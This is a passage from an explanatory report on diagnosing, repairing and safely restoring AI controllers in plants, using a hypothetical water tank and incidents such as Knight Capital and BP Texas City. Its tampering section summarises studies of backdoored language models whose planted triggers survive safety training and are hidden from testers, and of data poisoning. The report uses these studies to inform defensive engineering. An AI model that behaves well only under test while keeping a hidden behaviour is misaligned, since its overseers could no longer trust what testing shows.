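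This is a practical example of the Carnegie study's warning that people will have fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. Pendleton and colleagues argue that operators and governments should act now, because changing course will become difficult and extremely expensive once AI is built into these systems. That is a forecast, but the staffing calculation is a reason to take it seriously, since a utility needs years to replace five experienced operators, compared with months to buy a second valve.

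### Drills with the AI switched off

*The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the Mail & Guardian, distinguishes between being able to overrule an AI and being able to carry on without it. An organisation may keep its stop button but lose the ability to carry on if its staff no longer practise the work or its other sources of information have gone. The article proposes that control rooms sometimes run with part of the AI unavailable to find out which decisions become slower and which operations have to stop.

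The article also suggests a harder exercise in which the AI stays on. One data source becomes unreliable, communications slow down and sensors start to conflict. Finally, the organisers say that the AI is still working but nobody can rely on its advice. The exercise then shows how quickly the staff reduce the AI's authority, who is allowed to do it, and how long the staff can keep the essential work going. The article offers no trial results. This exercise resembles the Air France case more closely than a scheduled switch-off does, because the operators have to recognise the problem themselves.

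A sensible programme for the tank would include both manual shifts and simulator exercises. Each operator could run a full shift by hand every month or two, with the backup ready to take over. The only cost would be a day's savings on electricity. Less often, the trainers could use a simulator to rehearse failures that would be dangerous on the real tank, without telling the operators which fault to expect. The trainers should record how long it takes someone to notice the fault, how long it takes someone to control the valve, and the highest level reached. If the operators take 12 minutes to reach the valve instead of five, the alarm level has to come down from 7.7 m to 6.3 m.

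### When the plant is faster than people

There is a good case for not relying on people at all in some plants, since no amount of training would let them balance an electricity grid within milliseconds. Naming a person as the backup in such a plant mainly determines who is blamed if something goes wrong. Even with a minute or so to act, people can make matters worse, as the Air France crew's first actions did.

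An automatic backup can run the plant for the first seconds or hours and leave the slower decisions to people, as long as it can keep the plant safe for longer than they need to arrive, understand the situation and act.

The Air France case suggests how much this could help. The procedure that the crew missed uses known settings of nose angle and thrust, which don't require an airspeed reading. If a simple controller had held such settings for two minutes, the speed displays would have recovered before it stopped, and the pilots would have had time to think before they had to fly. This is hindsight, and engineers would have had to show that holding those settings was safe in turbulence and after other faults.

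A backup that handles the easy part also leaves people with the hard part, and with even less practice. Drills should therefore start with the plant in the state in which the backup will leave it. Suppose the tank's simplest backup shuts the valve when the water reaches 9 m, and the hospital draws water at the full rate for 40 minutes before anyone takes over. The operator starts with 3 m of water, falling by 0.15 m a minute. It takes five minutes to reach the valve and another seven and a half to turn the handwheel until the inflow matches the demand. By then, about 1.7 m of water is left in the tank.

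## How is a faulty AI controller diagnosed and repaired?

While the backup or an operator holds the tank's level, the engineers can work on the AI. They should not change anything at first, because recalibrating a sensor removes the error that may have misled the AI, and retraining replaces the model whose mistake they want to study. Either may be the right repair, but doing it too early destroys the evidence needed to confirm that.

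### What to save first

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to log an AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, so that they can analyse its behaviour afterwards. To reconstruct a fault, the engineers need some other records too:

| What to save | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The model file and its version number | Which model was running, and whether anyone had altered it |
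| The inputs the AI received | What information the AI had |
| The AI's outputs, and the commands that reached the valve | Whether a limit, a filter or the network changed a command on the way |
| Settings, such as targets, limits and an agent's instructions | Whether the AI was working towards the wrong goal |
| Versions of the surrounding software, and any random seed | Whether the engineers can reproduce the output |
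| Independent sensor records, including the valve's measured position | What the plant really did |
| Operators' actions | Whether a person overrode or adjusted something |
| Every change of the past few months | Where to look first |

The random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. CISA and its partners note that large language models usually have randomness built in, so the same input can produce different outputs. Without the seed, the engineers have to repeat the same input many times to reproduce the bad command. If it appears in 1% of runs, they need about 300 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

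Engineers rarely need to limit what they log to save storage space. If the tank's AI sends a command every 30 seconds and each record takes 10 kilobytes, a year of records takes about 10.5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A robotaxi's camera images take far more space, so its engineers have to choose what to keep.

### Replaying the fault

The engineers then load the saved model onto an isolated computer and feed it the recorded inputs. They make up to four comparisons:

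1. They compare the replayed outputs with the logged ones. If these differ, and randomness doesn't explain it, the cause is probably in the software, the hardware or the timing, or a different version of the model was running.
2. If the outputs match, they compare the AI's inputs with independent measurements. A mismatch points to a sensor or its data connection.
3. If the inputs were right, they ask whether the command suited them. A bad command from good inputs means that the model or its settings are at fault.
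4. If the command was also right, they compare it with the valve's measured position. A valve that didn't follow its command needs a mechanic.

Suppose the tank's log shows a level of exactly 6.00 m for 20 minutes, while the flow meters record 2 m³ a minute coming in and 0.5 m³ going out. The level must have risen 3 m, so the sensor readings are false. The replay gives the same "fully open" commands as the log, so the software ran as it was built to. The engineers then rerun the replay, replacing the false readings with a level that climbs from 6 m to 9 m. If the AI starts to close the valve at 8 m, the sensor caused the fault and the model needs no repair. If it still holds the valve open at 9 m, both the sensor and the model need repair.

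A replay is valid only until the AI acts differently from how it did in the original event. If it closes the valve at 8 m this time, the recorded readings above 8 m no longer apply, because the water would not have risen that far. From that point the engineers need a simulator, but the model may have learned its error from that same simulator.

A fault in the systems around an AI can also look like a fault in the AI. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a request comes from a person or a bot. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions put duplicate entries into a file that the model reads. Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019* reports that the file then exceeded a size limit in the software, which crashed the machines that route traffic. Retraining the model would not have fixed the problem,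 because the database change had caused it.

The database produced a new file every five minutes, and some of the files were bad. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers first suspected an attack. According to CircleID's *Configuration Chaos*, the failure began at 11:20 UTC, and the engineers had restored a known-good file by 14:30. When a fault comes and goes, listing everything in the system that runs on the same schedule can help find the cause.

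### When engineers can't reach the equipment

All this assumes that the engineers can access the logs. On 8 July 2022, in a failure that did not involve AI, the Canadian telephone and internet company Rogers lost its whole network for about a day. More than 12 million customers lost service, including emergency calls. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for the Canadian regulator, traces the failure to a filter that staff deleted while tidying up router settings. Without the filter, a flood of routing data reached the core routers, which crashed within minutes because nobody had set a limit on how much of this data they would accept.

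Rogers' engineers normally repaired routers through a separate management network, but that network ran over the core routers. When those failed, remote staff lost their access, and the company had to send people to the sites. The staff also relied on Rogers' phones and internet to talk to each other, so the company sent out SIM cards from competitors.

At first the engineers had no error logs from the failed routers, and they couldn't tell which change to reverse because they had made several in the same maintenance window. They took about 14 hours to identify the cause. Xona Partners found that the restoration then went ahead methodically.

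Rogers deleted the filter during the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. It had originally rated the project as high risk, but its risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating to "Low" after the earlier phases went well. The sixth phase therefore didn't require laboratory tests or senior approval. A plant could easily make the same mistake with model updates. Five successful updates are some evidence that the team is competent, but little evidence that a sixth update is safe if it changes something different.

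The tank's engineers should therefore ask what they would need for a repair if the plant's network were down. They should keep earlier versions of the model on a disk on site as well as in the cloud, and they need a way to reach the AI's computer that doesn't pass through anything the AI manages. Cloudflare found a similar weakness in its own emergency procedures and promised in *Code Orange* (2025) to remove circular dependencies, so that its staff can reach every system during an incident.

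### Comparing the repairs

The times below are rough estimates for a plant like the tank, and include basic checks:

| Repair | What it can fix | Time | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the surroundings (sensor, limits, software) | Bad inputs, software bugs, and model errors that a simple limit can contain | Hours to days | A new limit may block a command the plant needs |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Faults that a recent change introduced | Minutes to hours, if a tested copy exists | The old version may not suit the present plant or software |
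| Correct the model narrowly | A few known bad cases | Days | Other cases that depend on the same weights |
| Retrain | Drift, or situations missing from the training data | Weeks | Anything the old model did well |
| Replace the AI | A model that is unsuited to the task, or that nobody can trust again | Months | Operators' habits, and connections to other systems |

Fixing the system around the model is usually the best first step, even when the model is partly at fault, because the model stays the same and everything operators have learned about it remains true. If the tank's AI opens the valve too far when the water is above 8.5 m, engineers can contain the error in an afternoon by capping how far the valve opens above that height. CISA and its partners warn that engineers may struggle to find out why a model made a decision, which can lengthen recovery, but a cap works even without that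 explanation.

If there are too many caps, the rules may conflict with each other, and the AI may add so little that the backup could do the job alone. Caps also won't help much with drift. If a new housing estate has changed the pattern of demand, the AI needs new data, and rolling back would restore a model trained on even less data from the estate.

### When rolling back makes things worse

A rollback is attractive because it is usually fast and the older version has worked before, but that version may not work under current conditions. A rollback can also be slow, as Microsoft found when its email service failed for almost 24 hours from 12 November 2026. The cause was a defect that an earlier fix had introduced in July and that had done no visible harm for over three months. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together exposed it: maintenance had reduced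 capacity, traffic from another service had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak.

According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, Microsoft's normal rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse a change that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the old connection-handling code. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the pool. At first, waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers that came back, and they failed again.

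The company's tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and less powerful machines. Engineers who replay a fault in an AI controller should use the same type of computer, under the same load, as in operation. Otherwise, they may approve a system that is still faulty.

A rollback made matters worse at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. The case involved financial losses from conventional trading software, not physical danger from AI, but few failed repairs have such a detailed public record. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

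Knight had written new code for the system that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held a disused function called Power Peg. The setting, or flag, that activated the new code had once activated Power Peg, so orders that triggered the new code on seven servers triggered Power Peg on the eighth.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the system and didn't retest Power Peg. When the market opened, the eighth server sent orders without stopping.

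Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The flag was still set, so incoming orders activated Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

The staff had rolled back the code but not the flag that went with it. The equivalent mistake with an AI controller would be to restore an old model but keep the new model's input settings. Suppose the tank's engineers changed its level reading from metres to centimetres when they installed the new model. The old model would then receive 900 instead of 9. Engineers should therefore restore a complete set of model, software and settings that ran together, and try it on one machine or on recorded data before installing it everywhere.

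Knight also had evidence that nobody used. Seven of the eight servers were handling the orders correctly, so comparing their installed files with the eighth's would have exposed the difference. Before the market opened, the system had also sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A plant with a working backup can disconnect its AI before diagnosing it, which removes most of the pressure under which Knight's staff made their mistake.

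### Why correcting one case changes others

Correcting one output of a neural network usually changes others, because all its outputs depend on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary software, a programmer can often add a rule that applies to only one situation.

A model with only two weights is enough to see this. Suppose the tank's AI sets the valve opening, in percent, to

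u = 10 · r + 10 · s,

where *r* is the room left below the 10 m limit in metres, and *s* runs from 0 when electricity is expensive to 3 when it is very cheap. At a level of 9 m with very cheap electricity, *r* is 1 and *s* is 3, so the valve opens to 40%. The engineers think this is too much and want 20%. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this turns the formula into

u = 8 · r + 4 · s,

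which gives 8 + 12 = 20%, as intended.

The repair also changes a case that nobody meant to change, in which the water is at 2 m and electricity is fairly expensive, so *r* is 8 and *s* is 1. The old formula opened the valve to 90%, and the new one opens it to 68%. This 22-point change is larger than the 20-point repair itself. At full demand, the tank needs a 75% opening to hold its level. The water would have settled at 3.5 m under the old model, but it settles at about 1.1 m under the new one. If the inflow then failed, the hospital would have under 8 minutes of water instead of 23.

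For small changes, the same calculation works for a network with millions of weights. If the engineers shift the output for case *a* by δ, the output for case *b* shifts by roughly

δ · (g_a · g_b) / |g_a|²,

where each *g* lists how sensitive that case's output is to every weight. Two cases that rely on the same weights move together, even if they look unrelated to an engineer.

Experiments on language models have found side effects of this kind. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made a series of corrections to models using two methods designed to correct single facts. The models slowly lost earlier corrections and other abilities, then failed abruptly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The retrained model gave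 harmful or hostile answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, which the original model didn't do.

Routine updates can cause regressions too. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The cause is unclear because outsiders couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. An update may improve most things while making one worse.

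The effects may differ in size in a plant controller, which is much smaller than these models and has a narrower task. The same mechanism still applies, because it follows from the shared weights. Engineers can reduce the effects by mixing many old, correctly handled cases into the new training data.

They should also count the new mistakes separately, because overall accuracy can rise despite them. Suppose the old model handled 9,900 of 10,000 recorded situations correctly and the new one handles 9,930. The new model may have corrected 80 old mistakes and made 50 new ones. Those 50 deserve more attention than the net gain of 30, because the operators have never seen the AI fail in those situations and won't expect it.

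### When someone has tampered with the AI

The most recent working version is usually the best one to restore after an accidental fault, but it may be the worst one after an attack. Suppose the tank's engineers save a copy of the model on the first of each month, and in late June they discover an intruder who got in on 10 March. The copies from April, May and June may all contain the intruder's changes, so only the March copy or an older one is safe. The date of entry is also uncertain, since intruders often delete the logs that would reveal it.

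The engineers need a way to recognise a clean copy, commonly a *hash*. This is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. If the engineers recorded each version's hash at the time and kept the list where the intruder couldn't reach it, they can check any copy in seconds. CISA and its partners also recommend that operators establish a known good state, so that they can tell when to restore a system from backup.

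A clean model isn't enough if the computer around it is still compromised. The rebuild should go roughly in this order:

1. Install the operating system and control software on a wiped or new computer, from verified copies.
2. Load a model whose hash matches the protected list.
3. Compare every setting with the approved values, including those of the monitor and the backup.
4. Check any training data that the intruder could have edited, and leave out what nobody can verify.
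5. Issue new passwords, keys and access tokens from a clean machine, and only then reconnect the AI to the plant network.

The old credentials should already have been revoked during the shutdown. New ones are issued last because an intruder who still controls the old computer could read any issued earlier.

If no clean copy exists, research on language models suggests that further training may not remove the bad behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including a method in which testers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. The planted behaviour survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against the testers' inputs sometimes taught a model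 to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

Smaller models lost the behaviour more easily, so further training might work better on a compact plant controller. But the engineers couldn't confirm that the training had removed the behaviour. If the trigger occurs in one in a million possible inputs, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of including it, and the attacker can choose a much rarer trigger.

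Retraining from scratch discards the old weights, but it can plant the behaviour again if the data is still poisoned. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a trigger in language models of very different sizes, even though the largest had learned from over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A large, mostly clean data set therefore does not protect a model by itself. If the tank's engineers can't verify either the model or its data, they should run the tank on the backup and collect new data from sensors they have checked.

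### When nobody agrees on the cause

Repairs often have to start before anyone has determined what went wrong. In November 2026, several large American systems failed within about a week, including Microsoft's email, air traffic communications, JPMorgan Chase's banking services, systems at Apple and Marriott, and an internal network of the National Security Agency. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* reports that companies and officials blamed many of the failures on faulty updates, misconfiguration and technical errors, and denied that an attack or AI agents had caused them.

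The air traffic failure is the case most like a failure at a safety-critical plant. On the afternoon of 13 November, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control flights between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. Eastern time (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). Some radio and radar links kept working, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely (Travel Noire, *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*, 2026).

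FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes a preliminary account that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress. According to Bedford, a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He had trouble again on 13 November because the main fibre-optic line had a fault that he didn't know about. He "ultimately forced it through", and the router flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line. Repeated trouble with an installation is evidence of a fault, and the technician would have done better to look for it than to force the router through.

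The companies don't agree on who made the mistake. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Cisco, which makes one of them, says the two can work together and that L3Harris put the other type in the wrong part of the network, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in the Hindustan Times, *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the other, says its router performed as L3Harris had configured it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accused L3Harris of withholding its logs, which the company denies, and asked his department's inspector general to investigate.

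It is also unclear whether the failures shared a cause. One security executive told the Los Angeles Times that so many were unlikely to happen at once by chance, and Senator Mark Warner argued that AI had contributed indirectly, by finding software flaws so fast that organisations had to rush out repairs. But MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that a CISA official compared the week's outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit". A count like that gives a small website the same weight as the air traffic network, so it can't rule out a shared cause behind the largest failures. It does weaken the executive's argument, though, and nobody has published evidence that an AI controller failed in any of the outages.

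Without waiting for agreement on the cause, the FAA switched off the suspect function on about 60 other routers and suspended further installations. This lowered the risk whichever explanation was right. If the AI's supplier blamed the tank's level sensor and the sensor's maker blamed the AI, the tank's operators could similarly take both out of the control loop, run the tank on the backup with its own sensor, and test each suspect separately. They would also need their own copy of the logs, since either company might be slow to hand over records that suggested it was at fault.

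## When is it safe to give control back to the AI?

A repaired AI can cause an accident in its first hour back in control, because the plant, its alarms and its data may have changed while the AI was off. A few minutes of level readings can show that the example tank has recovered from a fault, but it can take months to show that the AI has recovered.

### Why restarting is a hazard

The figures on restarts come from refineries and chemical plants without AI. The US Chemical Safety Board's (CSB) *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) cites an internal analysis by the oil company Amoco, which found that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than in normal operation. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, puts the factor at five. A later CSB digest on start-ups cites a 2010 study that attributed half of all process safety incidents in refining to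 start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

These figures are old, and the factor of five, which rests on insurance data published in 1992, is only half of Amoco's. Their direction is consistent, though, and there are good reasons for it. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a safety bulletin for chemical engineers, lists valves in the wrong position, new or modified equipment, tired operators and pressure to resume production. It adds that some plants start up so rarely that the staff have little experience of the steps. The CSB (2005) also points out that many normally automatic systems run under manual control during a start-up.

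An AI also gets little practice at start-ups. If a plant starts up twice a year and each start takes a day, start-ups make up about 0.5% of the data a model could learn from.

The AI's data may also be stale. Suppose the tank's AI forecasts demand from the previous week's use and has been off for three weeks. If it resumes with its stored history, its forecast will rely on readings that are at least three weeks old. The engineers should clear that history and let the AI collect a week of new readings before it moves the valve.

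### Two fatal restarts

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a distillation tower after maintenance had pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. The tower was 52 m tall, but its level sensor covered only a 1.5 m span near the bottom. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 48 m while the control room display showed 2.4 m.

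The reading on the display had also been falling all morning. Once liquid covered the sensor, the reading depended on the liquid's density, which dropped as a furnace heated the tower. The sensor's alarm had been on since the night shift overfilled the tower at 3:09 a.m., so it could give no new warning, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded.

Operators had reported the faulty sensor before the restart, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair it and planned to do so afterwards. Technicians were testing the alarms when a supervisor told them that the unit was starting and there was no time for more checks. The supervisor then initialled the start-up procedure to confirm that the checks were complete.

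The flow meters were a better clue, showing about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving it, though even the 4,100 was false. But the operator's outflow screen didn't show the inflow. An AI that took over this tower would have received the same false reading of a falling level, so operators should compare every sensor an AI uses with an independent measurement before they return control.

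A restart in 2008 more closely resembles the return of a repaired controller. Bayer CropScience had upgraded the conventional control system of a pesticide unit in West Virginia during a long shutdown. The CSB (2011) found that pressure to resume production led the company to restart the unit before staff had calibrated the computers or finished their training on the new system. Operators also bypassed an interlock that should have kept reactive chemicals out of a vessel until it held hot, clean solvent. They had done this before with their managers' knowledge, but this time faulty equipment distracted them and they forgot to add the solvent. The vessel exploded, killing two workers.

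Operators should therefore avoid restarting a plant and introducing a changed controller at the same time. They can start the plant on its conventional controls, restore every bypassed alarm and interlock, and wait for flows and temperatures to settle before they consider returning control to the AI. If a backup kept the plant running throughout the repair, no start-up is needed.

### Restart locks

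Suppose the tank's AI is out of service until someone replaces a level sensor, and a storm cuts the power for a minute. When the power returns, the AI's computer starts, loads the model and begins sending valve positions again, even though nobody has replaced the sensor.

A restart lock prevents this. ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual*, for an industrial safety controller, instructs engineers to program such a lock if a process doesn't allow an automatic start after a power cut. The lock blocks the controller's safety outputs until a person acknowledges the restart, which should happen only when it is safe and someone has corrected the faults. The manual also warns that a power cut erases the controller's saved error information unless the program stores it permanently. The tank's engineers should also store the lock's state permanently, or a power cut could erase the record that the AI was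 locked out.

The lock should apply to the AI and not to the backup. If the tank supplies a hospital, the backup has to resume by itself as soon as it has power.

### Returning control in stages

CISA's joint guidance recommends testing an AI first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the plant. The realistic systems can include *hardware in the loop*, which means connecting real control equipment to a simulated plant. For the tank, a full return could look like this:

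| Stage | Entry test | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the cause | The plant is stable without the AI, and the evidence is safe | The fault recurs after the supposed cause has gone |
| Replay the failure | The engineers can reproduce the fault and explain it | The repaired AI repeats the bad command or makes new mistakes |
| Simulation | The AI passes the replay and a set of older cases | It fails when the valve is slow, a sensor sticks or demand drops to zero |
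| Shadow mode | It passes on the same type of computer that the plant uses | A recorded command would have triggered the monitor |
| Advice only | A month of live data, including conditions like those of the failure, without a dangerous command | Operators reject advice for a reason the AI should have taken into account |
| Narrow authority, such as daytime control between 4 m and 8 m | Operators have followed the advice for a month without trouble | The backup has to take over because of the AI |
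| Full authority | Three months without such a takeover, and a successful test of the backup | Any unexplained takeover, or a change to the model or the plant |

The durations are only examples. A stage needs to last until the AI has run under the conditions in which it failed. If it failed during a summer heatwave, a month without problems in November is little evidence that the repair worked.

In *shadow mode*, the AI runs on live data while the computer records its outputs without carrying them out. This is safe, but the AI's commands never affect the tank. If the AI would open the valve 10 points further than the backup does, the recording can't show whether the AI would correct the rising level an hour later. An accurate simulation can show this. When the AI only advises operators, they filter out its worst commands and may get used to accepting the rest.

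Not every repair needs all seven stages. If a level sensor failed and the model is unchanged, the engineers might replace the sensor, replay the failure, run the AI in shadow mode for a few days and then return control to it. A retrained model, or any AI that an intruder may have altered, should go through all seven stages.

#### Who approves each stage

Company practice at Texas City required a technical team to review the unit before it restarted after major maintenance, and required senior managers to sign the checklists and authorise the start-up. The safety coordinator responsible for that part of the refinery didn't know the requirement applied, so nobody carried out the review. On his supervisor's instructions, a trainee initialled other steps to confirm that there were enough staff and that any unsafe conditions had been corrected.

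The manager responsible for the tank's safety should make the final decision to give control back to the AI. The AI's supplier and the engineers who repaired it should provide evidence, but they have an interest in declaring the repair a success. Each approval should cite something another person can check, such as a replay log or a photograph of the reconnected float switch. Taking control away again should need no approval, so that an operator on a night shift can do it immediately.

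### How far the plant has to recover

Even when the AI works properly, the rule for switching back needs some care. In the narrow tank, the backup takes over at a reading of 9.3 m, which leaves room for the valve to close. Suppose the monitor returns control as soon as the reading drops to 9.29 m. Consumers are lowering the level by 0.01 m a second, and the AI still commands a fully open valve, which takes 20 seconds to open. The level after *t* seconds is

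h = 9.29 − 0.01t + 0.00125t²,

so it reaches 9.3 m again in about 9 seconds. The backup shuts the valve, the level drops to 9.29 m about 11 seconds later, and the cycle repeats. The backup takes over some 180 times an hour, which would soon wear out the valve. Sensor error could cause similar flipping even if the level stayed still.

Engineers prevent this with *hysteresis*, a gap between the two switching levels:

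- The backup takes over at 9.3 m.
- The AI regains control only after the reading has stayed at or below 8.5 m for 60 seconds.

Sensor error can make two readings differ by 0.2 m, and the 0.8 m gap is four times that. The 60 seconds cover 30 checks, so one false low reading can't return control to the AI. If the AI makes the same mistake every time, the backup now takes over about every four minutes instead of every 20 seconds.

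A longer wait isn't always safer. If the backup can only shut the valve, and consumers can draw three-quarters of the full inflow from the narrow tank, as they can from the wide one, it drains from 8.5 m to empty in under four minutes.

Jäger and colleagues apply the same idea to a delivery robot, which has several quantities to track. They combine these into a score, xᵀPx, that measures how far the robot is from its target state. The backup returns control to the AI once the score falls below a chosen fraction of its value at the edge of a certified region. They argue that this makes a fixed waiting time unnecessary, because the robot stays stable inside the region however often control switches between the AI and the backup.

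All these rules test the condition of the plant, which the backup has restored, so a broken AI would pass them too. The monitor should also count the takeovers and lock the AI out after, say, two in an hour, until someone has found the cause. Returning control automatically is reasonable after a brief disturbance, such as a gust of wind that pushes a robot off its path, but it is a poor response to contradictory sensor readings, a failed integrity check or an agent that has exceeded its authority.

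### Retraining while the backup is in control

In the original Simplex design, the main controller stays disabled after a dangerous command until a person re-enables it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a system that retrains a neural network while the backup controls the plant, then automatically returns control to the network.

Researchers tried two rules for returning control to the network. Under the first, the system simulates the network in control for a number of steps and returns control if the backup would not take over again. The second requires a minimum distance from the boundary at which the backup takes over. Their simulated rover had a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the backup took over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. The network regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away.

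While the backup is in control, the network continues to propose commands in shadow mode. The system simulates each one for a single step and gives the network a large penalty if the command would have required a takeover. Phan and colleagues tested this method on a simulated pendulum against a simpler one, which trains the network on the safe commands that replaced its own. Networks trained with penalties produced no dangerous commands in 1,000 test runs. Those trained on the replacements produced one in every run, because their training gave them no information about what was wrong with their own commands.

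The rover made 10,000 runs, and the backup had to take over in 456 of them. This gave the network about 71,000 retraining updates. The researchers then tested successive versions of the network from the same 1,000 starting positions:

| Retraining updates | Runs that would have needed a takeover | Runs that reached the target | Runs that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
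| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates focused on situations the rover had encountered, and they helped more than another three million steps of ordinary training. But partway through, more runs timed out than before retraining, so an operator who returned control after 20,000 updates would have had a safer rover that got stuck more often.

In a simulated artificial pancreas, all 1,000 test runs included a dangerous command at first, and none did after 61 updates. This overstates the benefit, because the researchers had deliberately undertrained the original network. The rover test was also limited, because the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing.

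These are early results from simulations, and a real plant may differ from the simulator used to check the network's proposals. The 2026 design by Jäger and colleagues, which they tested on a physical robot, also returns control automatically, but it leaves the neural network unchanged while the backup is in control. That approach seems better for safety-critical plants at present, because if the weights change during every takeover, the AI that regains control is an untested version. Engineers can still use the penalty method offline and put the result through the stages above.

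### How much testing can prove

Suppose an AI fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *N* hours without failing is e^(−λN). If the true rate were high enough to make this chance less than 5%, a failure-free test would be surprising. Setting

e^(−λN) = 0.05

gives λN ≈ 3. After *N* hours without a failure, the engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*N*.

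Showing that the tank's AI fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, or nearly three and a half years. If the AI fails once during the test, the upper bound on its failure rate after *N* hours rises to about 4.7/*N*, and the test has to last some 47,000 hours.

The ENEOS distillation tower's first trial under direct AI control lasted 35 days, or 840 hours. Even without a failure, a trial of that length can't rule out a rate of one failure every 280 hours, or about every 12 days. Four years of continuous operation would be about 35,000 hours, which would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to roughly one in 11,700 hours, if the company's account is complete. Similarly, the pancreas result of no failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 3 in 1,000.

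Thirty similar tanks could collect 30,000 hours in six weeks, but they would all be running in the same season and might all miss the same conditions. Simulated hours are easy to collect, but they cover only the conditions that somebody put into the simulator. Hours in shadow mode are also weaker evidence than hours in control.

Changing the model weakens all this evidence. Strictly speaking, the count of operating hours restarts at zero after retraining. A team that retrains every three months gets about 2,200 hours from each version, which at best is enough to show a failure rate below one in 730 hours. Replacing a sensor or adding a simple limit weakens the evidence less, which is another reason to prefer such repairs when they are enough.

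### Why the backup has to stay active

A working backup gives far more assurance than further testing can. Suppose the engineers have shown that the AI fails less than once in 10,000 hours. Monthly tests keep the backup in working order except for about 0.4% of the time. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, the AI fails while the backup is out of order less than

0.0001 × 0.004 = 0.0000004 times an hour,

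or once in 2.5 million hours, which is about 285 years. To show the same rate for the AI alone, they would need 7.5 million failure-free hours, or some 850 years. Shared causes will make the real figure worse.

After the AI has regained full authority, the backup should therefore stay powered, connected and able to take over. The monthly tests should also continue, even if the AI has performed well for a year.

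The people who can run the plant by hand are also part of its backup. A plant that cuts its control-room staff because the AI is back weakens that backup, and should assess the cut as carefully as a change to the model. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) repeats the agency's finding that the refinery had not assessed how budget cuts and staff reductions would affect safety, and that the disaster would have been less likely if it had.

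### The Boeing 737 MAX and an OpenAI agent

A conventional controller can need a lot of work before it returns to service, as the 737 MAX shows. Aviation authorities around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after two crashes involving its MCAS program killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed it to fly again in November 2020, 20 months later.

Boeing changed both the data MCAS used and what it could do. The old version relied on one sensor to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The new version compares two sensors, and if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight, much like a restart lock. It can activate only once for each high-angle event, and it can no longer push the nose down so far that the pilots can't correct it by pulling back on the control column.

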